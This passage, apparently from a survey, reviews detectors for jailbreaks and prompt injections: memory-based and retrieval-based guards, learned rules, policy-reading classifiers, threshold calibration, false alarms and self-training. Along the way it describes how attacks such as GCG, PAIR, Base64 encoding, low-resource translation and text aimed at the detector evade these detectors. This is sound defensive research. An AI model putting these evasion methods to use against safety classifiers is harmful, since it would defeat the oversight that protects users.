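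The codebook stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how well the detector learns a new attack type. The paper suggests updating the codebook with missed attacks in future work.

### A memory that updates itself

Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, present a detector that adds entries by itself. They call it MAAG (Multi-Agent Adaptive Guard) and compare it to the immune system, which responds faster to a pathogen it has met before. MAAG handles each prompt in four steps:

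1. It runs the prompt through an open language model and takes the activations at the last token, from the layer where stored attacks and stored harmless prompts differ most.
2. It retrieves the most similar stored activations, averages the attacks and the harmless prompts among them separately, and gives the new prompt the label of the closer average.
3. One language-model agent drafts a response, and a second agent checks whether it was right to answer or refuse. They repeat this until the second agent accepts the result.
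4. MAAG stores the activations under the final verdict. New entries go into a short-term memory that the search ignores, and only new kinds of attack and high-quality examples move to long-term memory.

No person checks the labels that MAAG's agents assign. If the agents mistake an attack for a harmless prompt and the entry reaches long-term memory, similar attacks will look more harmless. The short-term memory should limit how many such errors reach long-term memory, but Leng and colleagues don't report how many stored labels were wrong or describe a way to delete entries. MAAG stores activations and drafted responses instead of the original prompts, so an operator looking for a bad entry would have only the drafted responses to read.

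The main test used six kinds of attack, with 850 prompts each, on five open models. MAAG's average detection rate ranged from about 70% on Llama-2-7B to 93% on Mistral-7B, compared with 44% and 70% for Llama Guard. This test contained only attacks, so it could not measure false positives, but Leng and colleagues report few on three other datasets.

They also switched off parts of the system. The table gives the share of attacks caught on Llama-2-7B.

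| Attack | Memory only | Agents only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG: adds an optimized string of characters | 76% | 93% | 99% |
| AutoDAN: evolves jailbreak templates | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| PAIR: rewrites a request until the model complies | 72% | 57% | 76% |
| DrAttack: splits a request into harmless-looking parts | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| Base64: encodes the request | 0% | 88% | 60% |
| Zulu: translates the request into Zulu | 3% | 16% | 19% |

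The memory helped the system catch PAIR attacks but made it worse at catching DrAttack and Base64 attacks. The second agent also receives the memory's verdict, so an incorrect verdict of "harmless" may have misled it. Using a stronger language model helped more than adding the memory. With GPT-4 as the agents and no memory, average detection was 78%, compared with 70% for the full system, which used the smaller GPT-4o mini.

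In another experiment, detection improved over ten rounds of attacks when MAAG updated its memory and stayed flat when it didn't, but the paper doesn't report how closely the later attacks resembled the earlier ones. Leng and colleagues say MAAG adds about ten seconds per prompt, though their efficiency table suggests about three, if its units are seconds. Either delay would be long for a chatbot that has to check every message.

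### Putting examples in the prompt

A language model can often learn a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. A detector can therefore give a language model several stored examples along with the prompt being classified, rather than copying the label of the nearest example. This may allow the model to distinguish an attack from a prompt that has the same topic but a different purpose.

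*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector of this kind from Meta. Its library contains safe and unsafe texts, each with a label, an embedding and a short explanation of the label. For each prompt, the system finds the two nearest safe texts and the two nearest unsafe ones, and adds them to the input of a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. This model outputs one word, and the probability of "unsafe" is the score. Meta trained the model once to use such examples. Later changes to the library don't change its weights and take effect within minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining.

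Class-RAG's area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.229 on I2P++, a dataset of image-generator prompts unlike its training data. Adding 1,691 examples to its library, drawn from I2P++ and a second new dataset, raised the score to 0.791. Averaged over the original test and eight altered versions of it, the score was 0.235 with the old library, 0.501 with 212 added examples and 0.677 with all 1,691.

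These gains probably overstate what a defender could expect. All the unsafe texts in I2P++ come from one collection, and all the safe ones are captions of ordinary photographs, so an example that only teaches the model to recognize photo captions still raises the score. Even the smallest addition contained 87 unsafe examples, which the researchers had chosen to represent clusters of similar texts, whereas a defender with five attacks has too few to choose from.

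The number of examples shown with each prompt also matters. With the full library, the average score on I2P++ was 0.303 with no examples, 0.632 with two, 0.677 with four and 0.721 with eight, so the last four added little. The old library's score of 0.235 is lower than the score with no examples, so irrelevant examples may be worse than none.

To see how closely the model follows its examples, the researchers swapped all the labels in the library. This changed the verdict on 99.5% of the safe texts to "unsafe", but on only 12.3% of the unsafe texts to "safe". They attribute the difference to Llama's safety training. An operator can therefore use the library to block a new attack quickly, but may have much less success using it to correct a false alarm.

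### Turning failures into rules

A defender can also describe what the examples have in common and give the detector that description. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) automates this for guardrails on AI agents. Users report some of the guardrail's mistakes, and at the end of each day a stronger language model turns the new reports into at most three general rules, each with a recommended verdict. LiSA merges similar rules and counts how many cases support or contradict each one.

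When a new case arrives, LiSA retrieves the most relevant rules and gives them to the guardrail's language model. It holds back a general rule until there is enough evidence for it. To measure this, LiSA starts from the assumption that every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely for a new rule, updates this with the counts, and takes the value that the rule's accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. For a rule with *s* supporting cases and no contradictions, this lower bound is

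0.05<sup>1/(*s*+1)</sup>.

One supporting case gives a bound of 0.22, four give 0.549 and five give 0.61. The default threshold is 0.55, so a rule normally needs five supporting cases before LiSA uses it. This protects against a single mistaken report, but it also means the first report of a new attack may change nothing. LiSA allows a lower threshold for rules that recommend refusal, though Kim and colleagues didn't show how well that works.

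The researchers simulated five to ten days of use on two sets of privacy decisions and one set of harmful requests to agents. They compared LiSA with Synapse, which retrieves similar past cases, and ReasoningBank, which turns failures into broad rules. Each method learned only from its own mistakes, and the researchers tested it on scenarios it had not learned from. The table gives the average F1 score on the last day, both when the reports were correct and when a share of the labels were wrong.

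| Method | What it stores | All labels correct | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guardrail | Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Synapse | Past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank | Broad rules | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | Broad rules with an evidence threshold, and narrow exceptions | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Broad rules did clearly better than stored cases when the labels were correct. They did slightly worse when 20% of the labels were wrong, because a mistaken rule affects many later decisions, while a mislabelled case mostly affects similar cases. Kim and colleagues had to adapt both competing methods, which originally handled longer agent tasks, so the original versions might perform differently. None of the tests covered jailbreaks or prompt injections.

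Writing rules uses about 2,700 tokens of language-model input and output per reported failure, but this happens between updates and doesn't delay the guardrail's decisions. When a much smaller model wrote the rules, LiSA's F1 score fell from 0.962 to 0.915. LiSA rebuilds its rules from stored material at every update, so a bad rule may return if an operator deletes it but keeps the reports and drafts behind it.

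### Classifiers that read a policy

People can write the rules themselves. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, trained to apply whatever policy a developer gives them. The model reads the policy and the text, reasons about how the policy applies, and outputs a verdict. Changing the policy changes the detector immediately. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends this approach for new or changing harms and for developers who have too few examples to train a classifier. Sangfor's staff had already written a description of the classical-Chinese attacks that they could have put directly into such a policy.

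In an internal test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5's reasoning version. These figures understate accuracy on individual policies. With five policies, 86% accuracy on each would give about 47% overall if the errors were independent.

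On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, both models had F1 scores of about 80 out of 100. The report includes no test of whether adding a description of a new attack helps the models catch it.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the models, and that the models are slow and expensive to run on every text. Before running its own internal version, the company uses small, fast classifiers to select the texts that need closer review. Even so, this kind of reasoning used up to 16% of all computing power in some of its product launches.

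The models are still in use. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (October 2026) describes using the smaller one to look for prompt injections. Results from different papers are hard to compare because the models come without a default policy. *AprielGuard* (2025) used its own policy, *CourtGuard* (2026) used one from MLCommons, an industry group, and *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) used one with Llama Guard's 14 categories of harm. In that last paper, the smaller model handled jailbreaks better than Llama Guard, but not as well as the chatbot the paper had trained to resist them.

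An attacker can also try to manipulate a detector that follows written instructions. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, using user messages designed to make them say "access granted" against the developer's instructions. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. OpenAI doesn't recommend using them as chatbots, and a classifier that only judges the text may be harder to manipulate. But an attack can include a sentence meant for the detector, as the many-shot attacks in the Rapid Response benchmark did.

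### How far a stored example reaches

Whether these methods generalize weakly, as critics often say, depends on how a new attack differs from the stored one. The new attack might be a near-copy with a few changed characters, a paraphrase or translation, or the same technique applied to a different request.

A similarity search always recognizes an exact copy of a stored example, but small edits to a prompt can make it miss the match. In the I2P++ test with the enlarged library, random typos lowered Class-RAG's score only from 0.791 to 0.742, while punctuation inserted into words lowered it to 0.318. The same detector handled inserted punctuation almost perfectly on texts like its training data. The language model could evidently process such texts, so the altered prompts probably no longer retrieved the right examples. Cleaning up odd punctuation before the search might fix much of this.

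Translation did less damage, lowering detection by 4 to 13 points on the dataset where the codebook worked well. The choice of encoder mattered more in some cases. For attacks from the codebook's source dataset, machine-translated into Chinese, the detection rate was 21.6% with one encoder and 4.8% with another. However, Alanova and colleagues translated separate test attacks, not the stored ones, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewording a known attack.

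When a new request uses a known technique, detection depends on how much text the attacks share. MAAG's memory alone caught 95% of AutoDAN prompts, which contain long passages of similar role-play whatever the request. It caught none of the Base64 prompts, where a different request produces a different string of characters. The paper doesn't state which attacks were in the memory at the start, so some of these attacks may have been entirely new to the system.

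Letting a language model read the examples seems to improve generalization. In the Rapid Response benchmark, the guard with similar attacks in its prompt lost less effectiveness on altered attacks than the classifier on frozen embeddings did. Synapse also improved decisions in new scenarios by showing past cases to a language model. Weak generalization therefore mainly affects similarity search, though any system that retrieves examples by similarity can still miss relevant ones.

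### Why a rule can reach further

An embedding mixes an attack's technique with its topic, wording and length. Suppose the only known attack is a request for hacking help written in Caesar cipher, and a new one is a question about poisons written in Base64. Their embeddings may not be similar. Giving the detector the rule "decode any encoded text and judge the request inside" covers both attacks, because the rule doesn't depend on the topic or the encoding.

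The rule works only if whoever wrote it identified the right feature and the detector's model can decode Base64. The rule must also be included in the model's input. LiSA retrieves rules by their similarity to the incoming text, so it may not retrieve a rule about encodings when the text is a string of Base64. A policy-reading classifier avoids this problem because its input always includes the whole policy, but each new rule makes every check slower.

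A rule that leaves out details can also cause false alarms. For example, a rule that flags all requests in classical Chinese would flag those from literature students as well as those from Sangfor's attackers. Suppose a rule covers a share *P* of all traffic, and a share *η* of the texts it covers is malicious. Flagging all of them wrongly blocks *P*(1 − *η*) of all traffic, while allowing all of them lets through attacks amounting to *Pη* of all traffic. If the rule covers 1% of traffic and 30% of that is malicious, flagging it all blocks harmless texts amounting to 0.7% of traffic. This one rule would use up most of a 1% false-positive budget.

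Kim and colleagues use the smaller of these two errors, *P* min(*η*, 1 − *η*), as the upper limit on how much error narrower rules could remove compared with the best single verdict. This limit is zero when all the covered texts deserve the same verdict, so LiSA adds narrow rules only where it finds similar cases with different labels. In one example, telling someone that a friend had attended a lecture was usually acceptable for public lectures but not for meetings of fringe groups, so LiSA wrote a separate rule for each verdict and listed the details that distinguished the cases.

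LiSA's F1 score fell from 0.962 to 0.931 without these narrow rules. Removing the evidence threshold instead barely changed the score when all the reports were correct, but lowered it from 0.917 to 0.854 when 20% of the labels were wrong. A defender who writes rules from a handful of attacks risks both making them too broad and relying on wrong labels, and needs harmless texts in the same style to find out where a rule should stop applying.

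## Setting the threshold and measuring success with few examples

Detectors usually give each text a score, and the developer must decide how high a score should block it. With thousands of labelled attacks, the developer can try many thresholds and keep the one that best balances misses and false alarms. Five attacks are too few for that, and a badly chosen threshold can make a detector perform poorly even when its scores separate attacks from harmless texts quite well. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors on 47,611 texts in *From Detection to Decision*. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, but at a false-positive rate of 1% they caught only 0.9% to 12.5% of the attacks.

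Detection would probably work better in everyday use than in this test. Nearly all of the 5,630 harmless texts came from *PIDS-Bench*, which includes many that resemble attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no more than 56 harmless texts can score above the threshold, so a few hundred that resemble attacks can push it very high.

### A threshold from harmless text alone

Defenders have few examples of a new attack but plenty of harmless text, and they can set the threshold from that alone:

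1. Choose the false-positive rate *α* that users will tolerate, such as 1%.
2. Collect harmless texts like those the detector will meet in use, leaving out any that it trained on.
3. Score them, and place the threshold so that a share *α* of the scores lie above it.
4. Measure the false-positive rate again on a separate set of harmless texts.

In the notation of Tehabsim and colleagues, adapted slightly, the threshold is

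*γ* = *Q*<sub>1−*α*</sub>({*s*(*x*) : *x* ∈ *C*}),

where *C* is the harmless sample and *Q*<sub>1−*α*</sub> is the score that a share 1 − *α* of the sample does not exceed. Any update that changes the scores makes the old threshold obsolete, so the defender has to repeat the procedure each time.

A monitor that watches a whole stream of prompts can use the same idea. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* picks the lowest threshold that keeps alarm rates under limits fixed in advance, both on streams from a single known source and on streams that switch between known sources. It uses no data from the new source to choose the threshold.

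The sample of harmless texts used to set the threshold has to be large. With 200 texts and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold depends on the two or three highest scores, and the true rate could be about 3% by chance alone. With 10,000 texts, the true rate would usually be between 0.8% and 1.2%.

The sample also has to be free of attacks, which raw traffic isn't. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 real prompts. Suppose a developer treated all of those prompts as harmless and set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. About 20 prompts could then score above it. Even a detector that ranked every jailbreak above every harmless prompt would miss 34 of the 54.

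The source of the harmless texts used to set a threshold can matter more than their number. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a tidy collection of written instructions, and applied them to real users' prompts from ToxicChat. The jailbreak detector MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model it ran on. Chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%. Calibrating on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts gave fewer false alarms, so the main problem was the kind of text.

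A threshold that is too low also makes a detector look better at catching attacks. With the Dolly threshold, MTK on Llama-2-7B caught an average of 96.5% of jailbreaks across twelve families. A threshold from ToxicChat lowered the false-positive rate from 23.6% to 5.4%, but the average share of jailbreaks caught fell to 57.0%.

Harmless text gives no information about the miss rate, which can change abruptly near the threshold. On Llama-2-7B, MTK caught 11.4% of the attacks from SAA, a method that adds an optimized string to a request, at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. At a false-positive rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them. A defender with only harmless scores couldn't have predicted this jump, but even a few attacks held back from training might have revealed it, since about nine in ten SAA attacks scored just under the stricter threshold.

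### One attack in 10,000 prompts

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malicious prompts with a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million prompts, 100 are malicious, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless prompts, so fewer than one in 100 of its alarms is correct.

More generally, if a share *π* of prompts is malicious, the detector catches a share *d* of them, and its false-positive rate is *f*, the share of correct alarms is

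*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

| False-positive rate | True alarms per million | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 48.7% |

Catching every attack would add only five true alarms, while lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.9% would remove about 1,000 false ones. The table overstates detection at stricter thresholds because it holds the rate at 95%, when in practice it falls as the threshold gets stricter. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument from base rates and therefore compares injection detectors at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its own detector caught 65.3% of injections, and the best earlier one, Meta's Prompt Guard, caught 9.4%, though PromptShield's had the advantage of training on data from the same benchmark.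 At the base rate used here, even 65.3% detection would mean about 65 true alarms and 1,000 false ones per million prompts.

Low precision is more tolerable if an alarm only sends the text to a slower, better detector. But that second detector also needs a sensible threshold. Lan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the second detector and set its threshold so that it missed no attacks in a calibration set. At that threshold, it flagged 98.6% of the harmless texts. For the whole system to miss at most 1% of attacks in the main test, the small detectors had to send more than 91.8% of all texts to GPT-5.5, and the system blocked over 40% of the harmless ones.

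### Thresholds that do not carry over

A threshold of 0.5 can miss most attacks, though it looks like the natural choice for the many detectors that output a probability. In the test by Lan and colleagues, both versions of Prompt Guard 2, the successor to Prompt Guard, missed more than 90% of the attacks at that threshold. A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the detector's raw score by a positive constant *T* before turning it into a probability. This made the larger version less overconfident, raising its average probability for the attacks it missed from 0.01 to 0.29. It still missed all of them at 0.5, because their scores stayed negative after the division, and a negative score gives a probability below 0.5.

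No other fixed threshold is safe either. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time, the threshold with the best F1 score on the held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Using 0.5 lowered F1 by 17 points on the indirect injections in BIPIA but by less than one point on some other datasets. The best threshold varies partly because the datasets contain different shares of attacks. BIPIA is 95% malicious, so a very low threshold flags few harmless texts by mistake. Finding these thresholds also required labels from the held-out dataset, which a defender facing a new attack wouldn't have.

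Comparing detectors at their default thresholds can make the worse one look better. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's linear probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks and Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5%, but the probe also flagged 6.8% of harmless texts, compared with 0.4% for Prompt Guard 2. The table compares the probe with two of Meta's detectors after Fomin adjusted the probe's threshold to match each detector's false-positive rate.

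| Attacks caught | Prompt Guard 2 (0.4% false positives) | Probe at 0.4% | Llama Guard (3.0% false positives) | Probe at 3.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Password extraction | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% |

On everything except plain harmful requests, the probe does worse than Prompt Guard 2 at the strict setting and better than Llama Guard at the looser one. Prompt Guard 2's 100% in the last row may be misleading, because all the password attempts came with the same system prompt, and it might have reacted to that prompt.

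### False alarms on harmless look-alikes

A detector can have a low false-positive rate on ordinary traffic but a much higher one on harmless texts that resemble attacks. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test for this called NotInject. They identified words, such as "ignore", that rank much higher by frequency in known injections than in harmless prompts, then used a language model and three human reviewers to help remove irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless texts, each containing one to three of these trigger words. Prompt Guard flagged 99% of the texts, and ProtectAI's detector flagged 43%. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 0.3%, but caught only 28% of the attacks in a separate test.

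Adding generated attacks to the training data can increase false alarms, as Li and Liu found with their own detector. Their roughly 77,000 training texts included 435 generated ones, which they added mostly to cover formats such as emails and spreadsheets that were rare in the rest. Adding the generated texts raised detection from 70.2% to 76.0%, but it also raised false alarms on NotInject from 25% to 36%.

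To reduce false alarms, Li, Liu and colleagues fed the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so the detector had wrongly learned to associate any token it flagged with attacks. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing such tokens and retrained the detector from scratch. False alarms fell to 13%, and detection rose slightly, to 77.4%. Fine-tuning the existing detector on the new texts left false alarms at 32%, so a quick update may not remove a shortcut the detector has already learned. The work later appeared as *PIGuard* (2025).

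The improvement may be partly specific to NotInject, since the same model wrote both the new training texts and the test from the same instructions. *PIDS-Bench* gives a reason to suspect this. Its harmless look-alikes include 872 prompts from public collections about security, system prompts and similar subjects. The best of the three detectors trained for the benchmark had an F1 score of 0.988 on the ordinary test but flagged 31% of these prompts. Extra training on purpose-written harmless look-alikes nearly eliminated false alarms on other purpose-written ones, but not on the prompts from public collections.

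Moving the threshold didn't solve the problem. In one run, the same detector scored 63% of the look-alikes at 0.1 or below and 32% at 0.9 or above, so it misclassified about a third of them with high confidence. When the F1 score had to stay at 0.95 or above, the lowest false-positive rate on the public prompts averaged 23%. Across five runs that differed only in their random seed, the threshold that maximized F1 on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Performance hardly changed between runs, because so few texts had intermediate scores.

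Newer general-purpose guards do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* reports that Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the texts with one trigger word and only 3 of the 113 texts with three trigger words. But NotInject has been public since 2024, so developers may have trained on it or on similar texts. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) tested for missed attacks and false alarms using texts generated to fit a particular application. A detector they trained on such data made far fewer errors of both kinds, and they report that it also did well on outside benchmarks.

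### How little a handful of attacks can prove

If a detector's true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent attacks is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

*m* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

If a detector catches all 20 attacks in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it catches all the attacks in a test of only five, the miss rate could be as high as 45%. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the detector must catch 59 attacks without a miss. To show that it is below 1%, it must catch 299.

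Comparisons between detectors have the same problem. If one detector catches 19 of 20 attacks and another catches 17, they may disagree on only two. Even if the detectors are equally good, there is a 50% chance that one of them will catch both of those attacks and the other will miss both.

Attacks that a detector has trained on don't count towards *n*. A defender with ten examples can train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat this until each example has been tested once. This uses the data well but still gives only ten outcomes.

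The formula assumes that attacks are independent, but the attacks in large test sets often aren't. On Mistral-7B, MTK caught all 500 released SAA prompts, which by the formula would put the miss rate below 0.6%. But all 500 contain the same harmful request and differ mainly in the added string. The result also depended on the 1,600 reference prompts that MTK compares each text with. When Tehabsim and colleagues drew other reference prompts from the same sources, MTK's detection rate on a fixed set of SAA prompts ranged from 0% to 100%.

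Among 50 random seeds, the settings released with MTK ranked first by average AUC on three language models and second on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why, but someone applying the method to a new attack should expect more typical results.

### Labels that go into tuning

Besides the threshold, researchers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the temperature of a contrastive loss or the number of prototypes. If they use hundreds of labelled examples to make these choices, a method that trains on eight has used hundreds. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, the *k* examples have to serve for tuning as well as training.

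"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tested how much ADAPET, then a leading method for fine-tuning a language model on 32 examples, gains when its settings are chosen using extra labels from a full validation set. The paper compared 16 combinations of when training stopped and how many words were masked. Choosing the best combination for each of eight tasks with the full validation set gave an average score of 77.2. Choosing by cross-validation within the 32 examples gave 73.0, slightly worse than the 73.9 expected from a random choice. Some of the best combination's lead comes from using the same data to select and score it. Still, ADAPET appeared to beat an older method, which scored 74.1, only when its settings were chosen with the extra labels. A preliminary analysis suggested that reliably choosing better-than-average settings would take several thousand examples.

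The wording of a language model's instructions is a setting too. On factual questions, using five examples to choose the wording closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one, and using up to 40 examples brought no clear improvement. Detectors can be just as sensitive to wording. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four different instructions for judging prompts, and it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections. A defender with five attacks might well pick the wording that caught 93%, but that wording also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA.

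Work on few-shot text classification often relies on extra labeled examples for tuning, as Gunel and colleagues did when they tuned their contrastive loss. A defender can avoid this by tuning on older attack types. The defender treats several known types as new, finds settings that work with *k* examples of each, and keeps those settings when a new type actually arrives. Most defenders have the data this requires, but Perez and colleagues class it as a separate kind of few-shot learning because the data comes from other tasks. They also recommend that researchers count validation examples among the shots and, ideally, run the final test only once.

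### A fair test

A fair comparison of few-shot methods on malicious prompts could follow these steps:

1. Withhold an entire attack type, and take its support examples and test examples from different sources.
2. Remove near-duplicates across the split, and keep every paraphrase or generated variant on the same side as its original.
3. Fix all settings using older attack types.
4. For each *k*, draw the support set at least 20 times, and give every method the same draws, encoder and generated variants.
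5. Plot the miss rate against *k*, starting from zero.
6. After every update, reset the threshold on harmless text to the same false-positive rate, then measure false alarms on new traffic and on look-alikes in the style of the attack.
7. Test the older attack types again at the new threshold.

Repeated draws matter because a defender gets only one support set, and a method with a good average may fail on one set in five. Random draws still give optimistic results, since the first few examples of a new attack often come from one person or website and resemble each other. Starting the plot at zero examples separates what the detector learned from what it already caught. Fixing the false-positive rate prevents a method from looking better just because it raises fewer false alarms while missing more attacks, as JDPI did.

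Splitting the data by dataset can still leave copies of the same text in both the training and test sets. Fomin found that 10.5% of the texts had exact copies in another dataset, all of them harmless, so a detector could have trained on some of the "unseen" harmless prompts. *PIDS-Bench* keeps all versions of a text on the same side of the split. For its tests in specialized fields such as law and medicine, it also removes any text whose short character sequences are too similar to those of a training text.

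None of these steps measures how well a detector withstands attackers who adapt to it.

Published studies often hold out attack types or datasets, but they usually don't repeat the test with different support sets, fix the false-positive rate or check performance on older types. Tehabsim and colleagues held the false-positive rate near a fixed target and rechecked the other families after adding examples of SAA, but they added 200 examples at once and averaged over only three reference sets. Lan and colleagues fixed every setting before their final test but gave no confidence intervals. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* comes closest to plotting results against *k*, but it covers only one new attack type and has no cross-entropy baseline.

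## Finding the first examples and updating a deployed detector

Few-shot methods assume that the defender already has a few examples of the new attack, so they can't be used until a person or an automated tool has found some. In a running system, staff then have to confirm that the examples belong to a real attack type, train the detector on them, check that it still catches older attacks, and release the new version.

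People find many of the first examples of a new type of malicious prompt. Anthropic lists a bug bounty, threat intelligence and offline monitoring among its safeguards. At Sangfor, security staff collect new techniques from customer reports, internal attack exercises, preprints and security forums. Ming and colleagues explain that techniques vary too much for automatic detection to be reliable. The table compares three systems that automate more of the process.

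| System | What starts an update | Examples of the new type | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly self-training, from Piet and colleagues | The calendar | None with human labels, but about a month of labelled traffic at the start | Attacks that differ sharply from earlier ones |
| AdaptiveGuard | A prompt unlike the training data | One per update, and often two in total | Harm in ordinary wording |
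| SESG, Sangfor's update system | Staff confirm a new technique or topic | At least 30 | Threats that nobody reports and that form no large cluster in traffic |

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the first month of their 2023 record and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Weekly retraining on fresh human labels would prevent this, but labelling every prompt costs too much. The researchers therefore tried self-training:

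1. The current detector labels every prompt that arrives during the week.
2. The system adds these prompts to the training data and treats the labels as correct.
3. It trains a new detector on everything collected so far, and uses that detector for the following week.

With no human labels after the first month, this detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Weekly retraining on human labels gave the same result, while the fixed detector missed 4.2%.

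Self-training works when the detector already gets most of the new prompts right. Suppose a new attack type appears, and the detector labels a share *r* of its prompts malicious. If the encoder can't tell these prompts apart, the retrained detector has to give them all the same probability *p*, and its average cross-entropy loss on them is

−*r* log *p* − (1 − *r*) log(1 − *p*).

This is lowest at *p* = *r*. If the old detector caught 80% of the prompts, the new one gives all of them a probability of 0.8 and flags every one at a threshold of 0.5. If the old detector caught 10%, the new one gives them all 0.1 and flags none. Retraining therefore corrects the old detector's errors if it missed fewer than half of the prompts, but reinforces them if it missed more than half. Real detectors can partly tell the prompts apart, so the effect is less clear-cut.

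In the 2023 data, jailbreaks changed slowly enough for self-training to work, probably in part because of how the researchers built the dataset. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks come from 76 templates, each combined with many harmful questions. The researchers drew ten a day, favouring templates that were popular or gaining votes on JailbreakChat. Most attacks in a given week therefore used a template that the detector had already processed. Real traffic may contain more one-off attacks, which the researchers deliberately left out.

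The first detector also has to be good. The table gives miss rates at a 1% false-positive rate, by how much human-labelled data the detector started with.

| Weekly retraining | One week of labelled data | One month of labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| On the detector's own labels | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| On human labels | 0.2% | 0.2% |

When the detector started with one week of data, self-training did no better than leaving it alone at this threshold, though at a false-positive rate of 0.3% self-training still lowered the miss rate from 4.5% to 2.7%. The one-week figures come from single runs, so the difference between 2.0% and 2.5% may be chance, but human labels clearly did better than either self-training or leaving the detector alone.

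The gap between human labels and the model's own labels was even wider when Piet and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a final layer. Without retraining, the model's miss rate was 3.6%. Retraining on human labels lowered it to 0.1%, the best result of any model they tried, while retraining on the model's own labels raised it to 4.4%. The frozen encoder could represent the newer jailbreaks well enough, so the errors came from the labels.

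Retraining only on the prompts the detector was least certain about also failed. With the most uncertain half of the data, the miss rate was 2.2%, slightly worse than with no retraining. The prompts a detector is uncertain about are also the ones it most often mislabels.

### Testing what a suspicious prompt does

A sudden new technique needs a signal that doesn't depend on the detector's own judgement. Piet and colleagues developed one that they call active monitoring. It relies on the fact that a reusable jailbreak gets a model to answer many different harmful questions, whatever the jailbreak looks like:

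1. Keep only prompts that drew a harmful answer, according to an automatic moderation service.
2. Have a language model separate the harmful question from the text around it.
3. Insert ten other harmful questions into that text, each about a different kind of harm, and send the results to a small language model.
4. Count the different kinds of harm in the answers, and report a jailbreak if there are at least five.

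Counting kinds of harm is better than counting harmful answers because a model sometimes answers the original question instead of the inserted one. It may then give ten harmful answers that are all about the same thing.

The researchers also tested the method on two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG, that did not appear in the 2023 data. The self-trained detector caught 9% of the AutoDAN prompts and 12% of the GCG prompts, while active monitoring caught 40% and 59%. By the argument above, self-training on a wave of such attacks would mostly have taught the detector that they were harmless.

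Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the 2023 jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer, but only 81.5% of all attempts, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It can't find an attack until one has succeeded, and it misses jailbreaks written for a single question because they fail with the other ten questions. It also works less well when part of the prompt is gibberish, because the language model then has trouble separating the question from the attack. These limits make it a poor replacement for a detector, but it is more promising as a source of first examples, because an analyst needs to see only one successful attack to start collecting others.

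### Treating unusual prompts as new attacks

*AdaptiveGuard* describes a detector that looks for new attacks in the prompts themselves. Researchers at two Australian universities developed it with Transurban, a toll-road company that runs a customer-service chatbot. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters to separate safe from unsafe requests, using about 19,000 ordinary prompts, none longer than 100 characters.

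During training, a second loss teaches the model to respond differently to unfamiliar text. It uses a quantity called energy,

*E*(*x*) = −*T* log Σ<sub>*i*</sub> e<sup>*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*</sup>,

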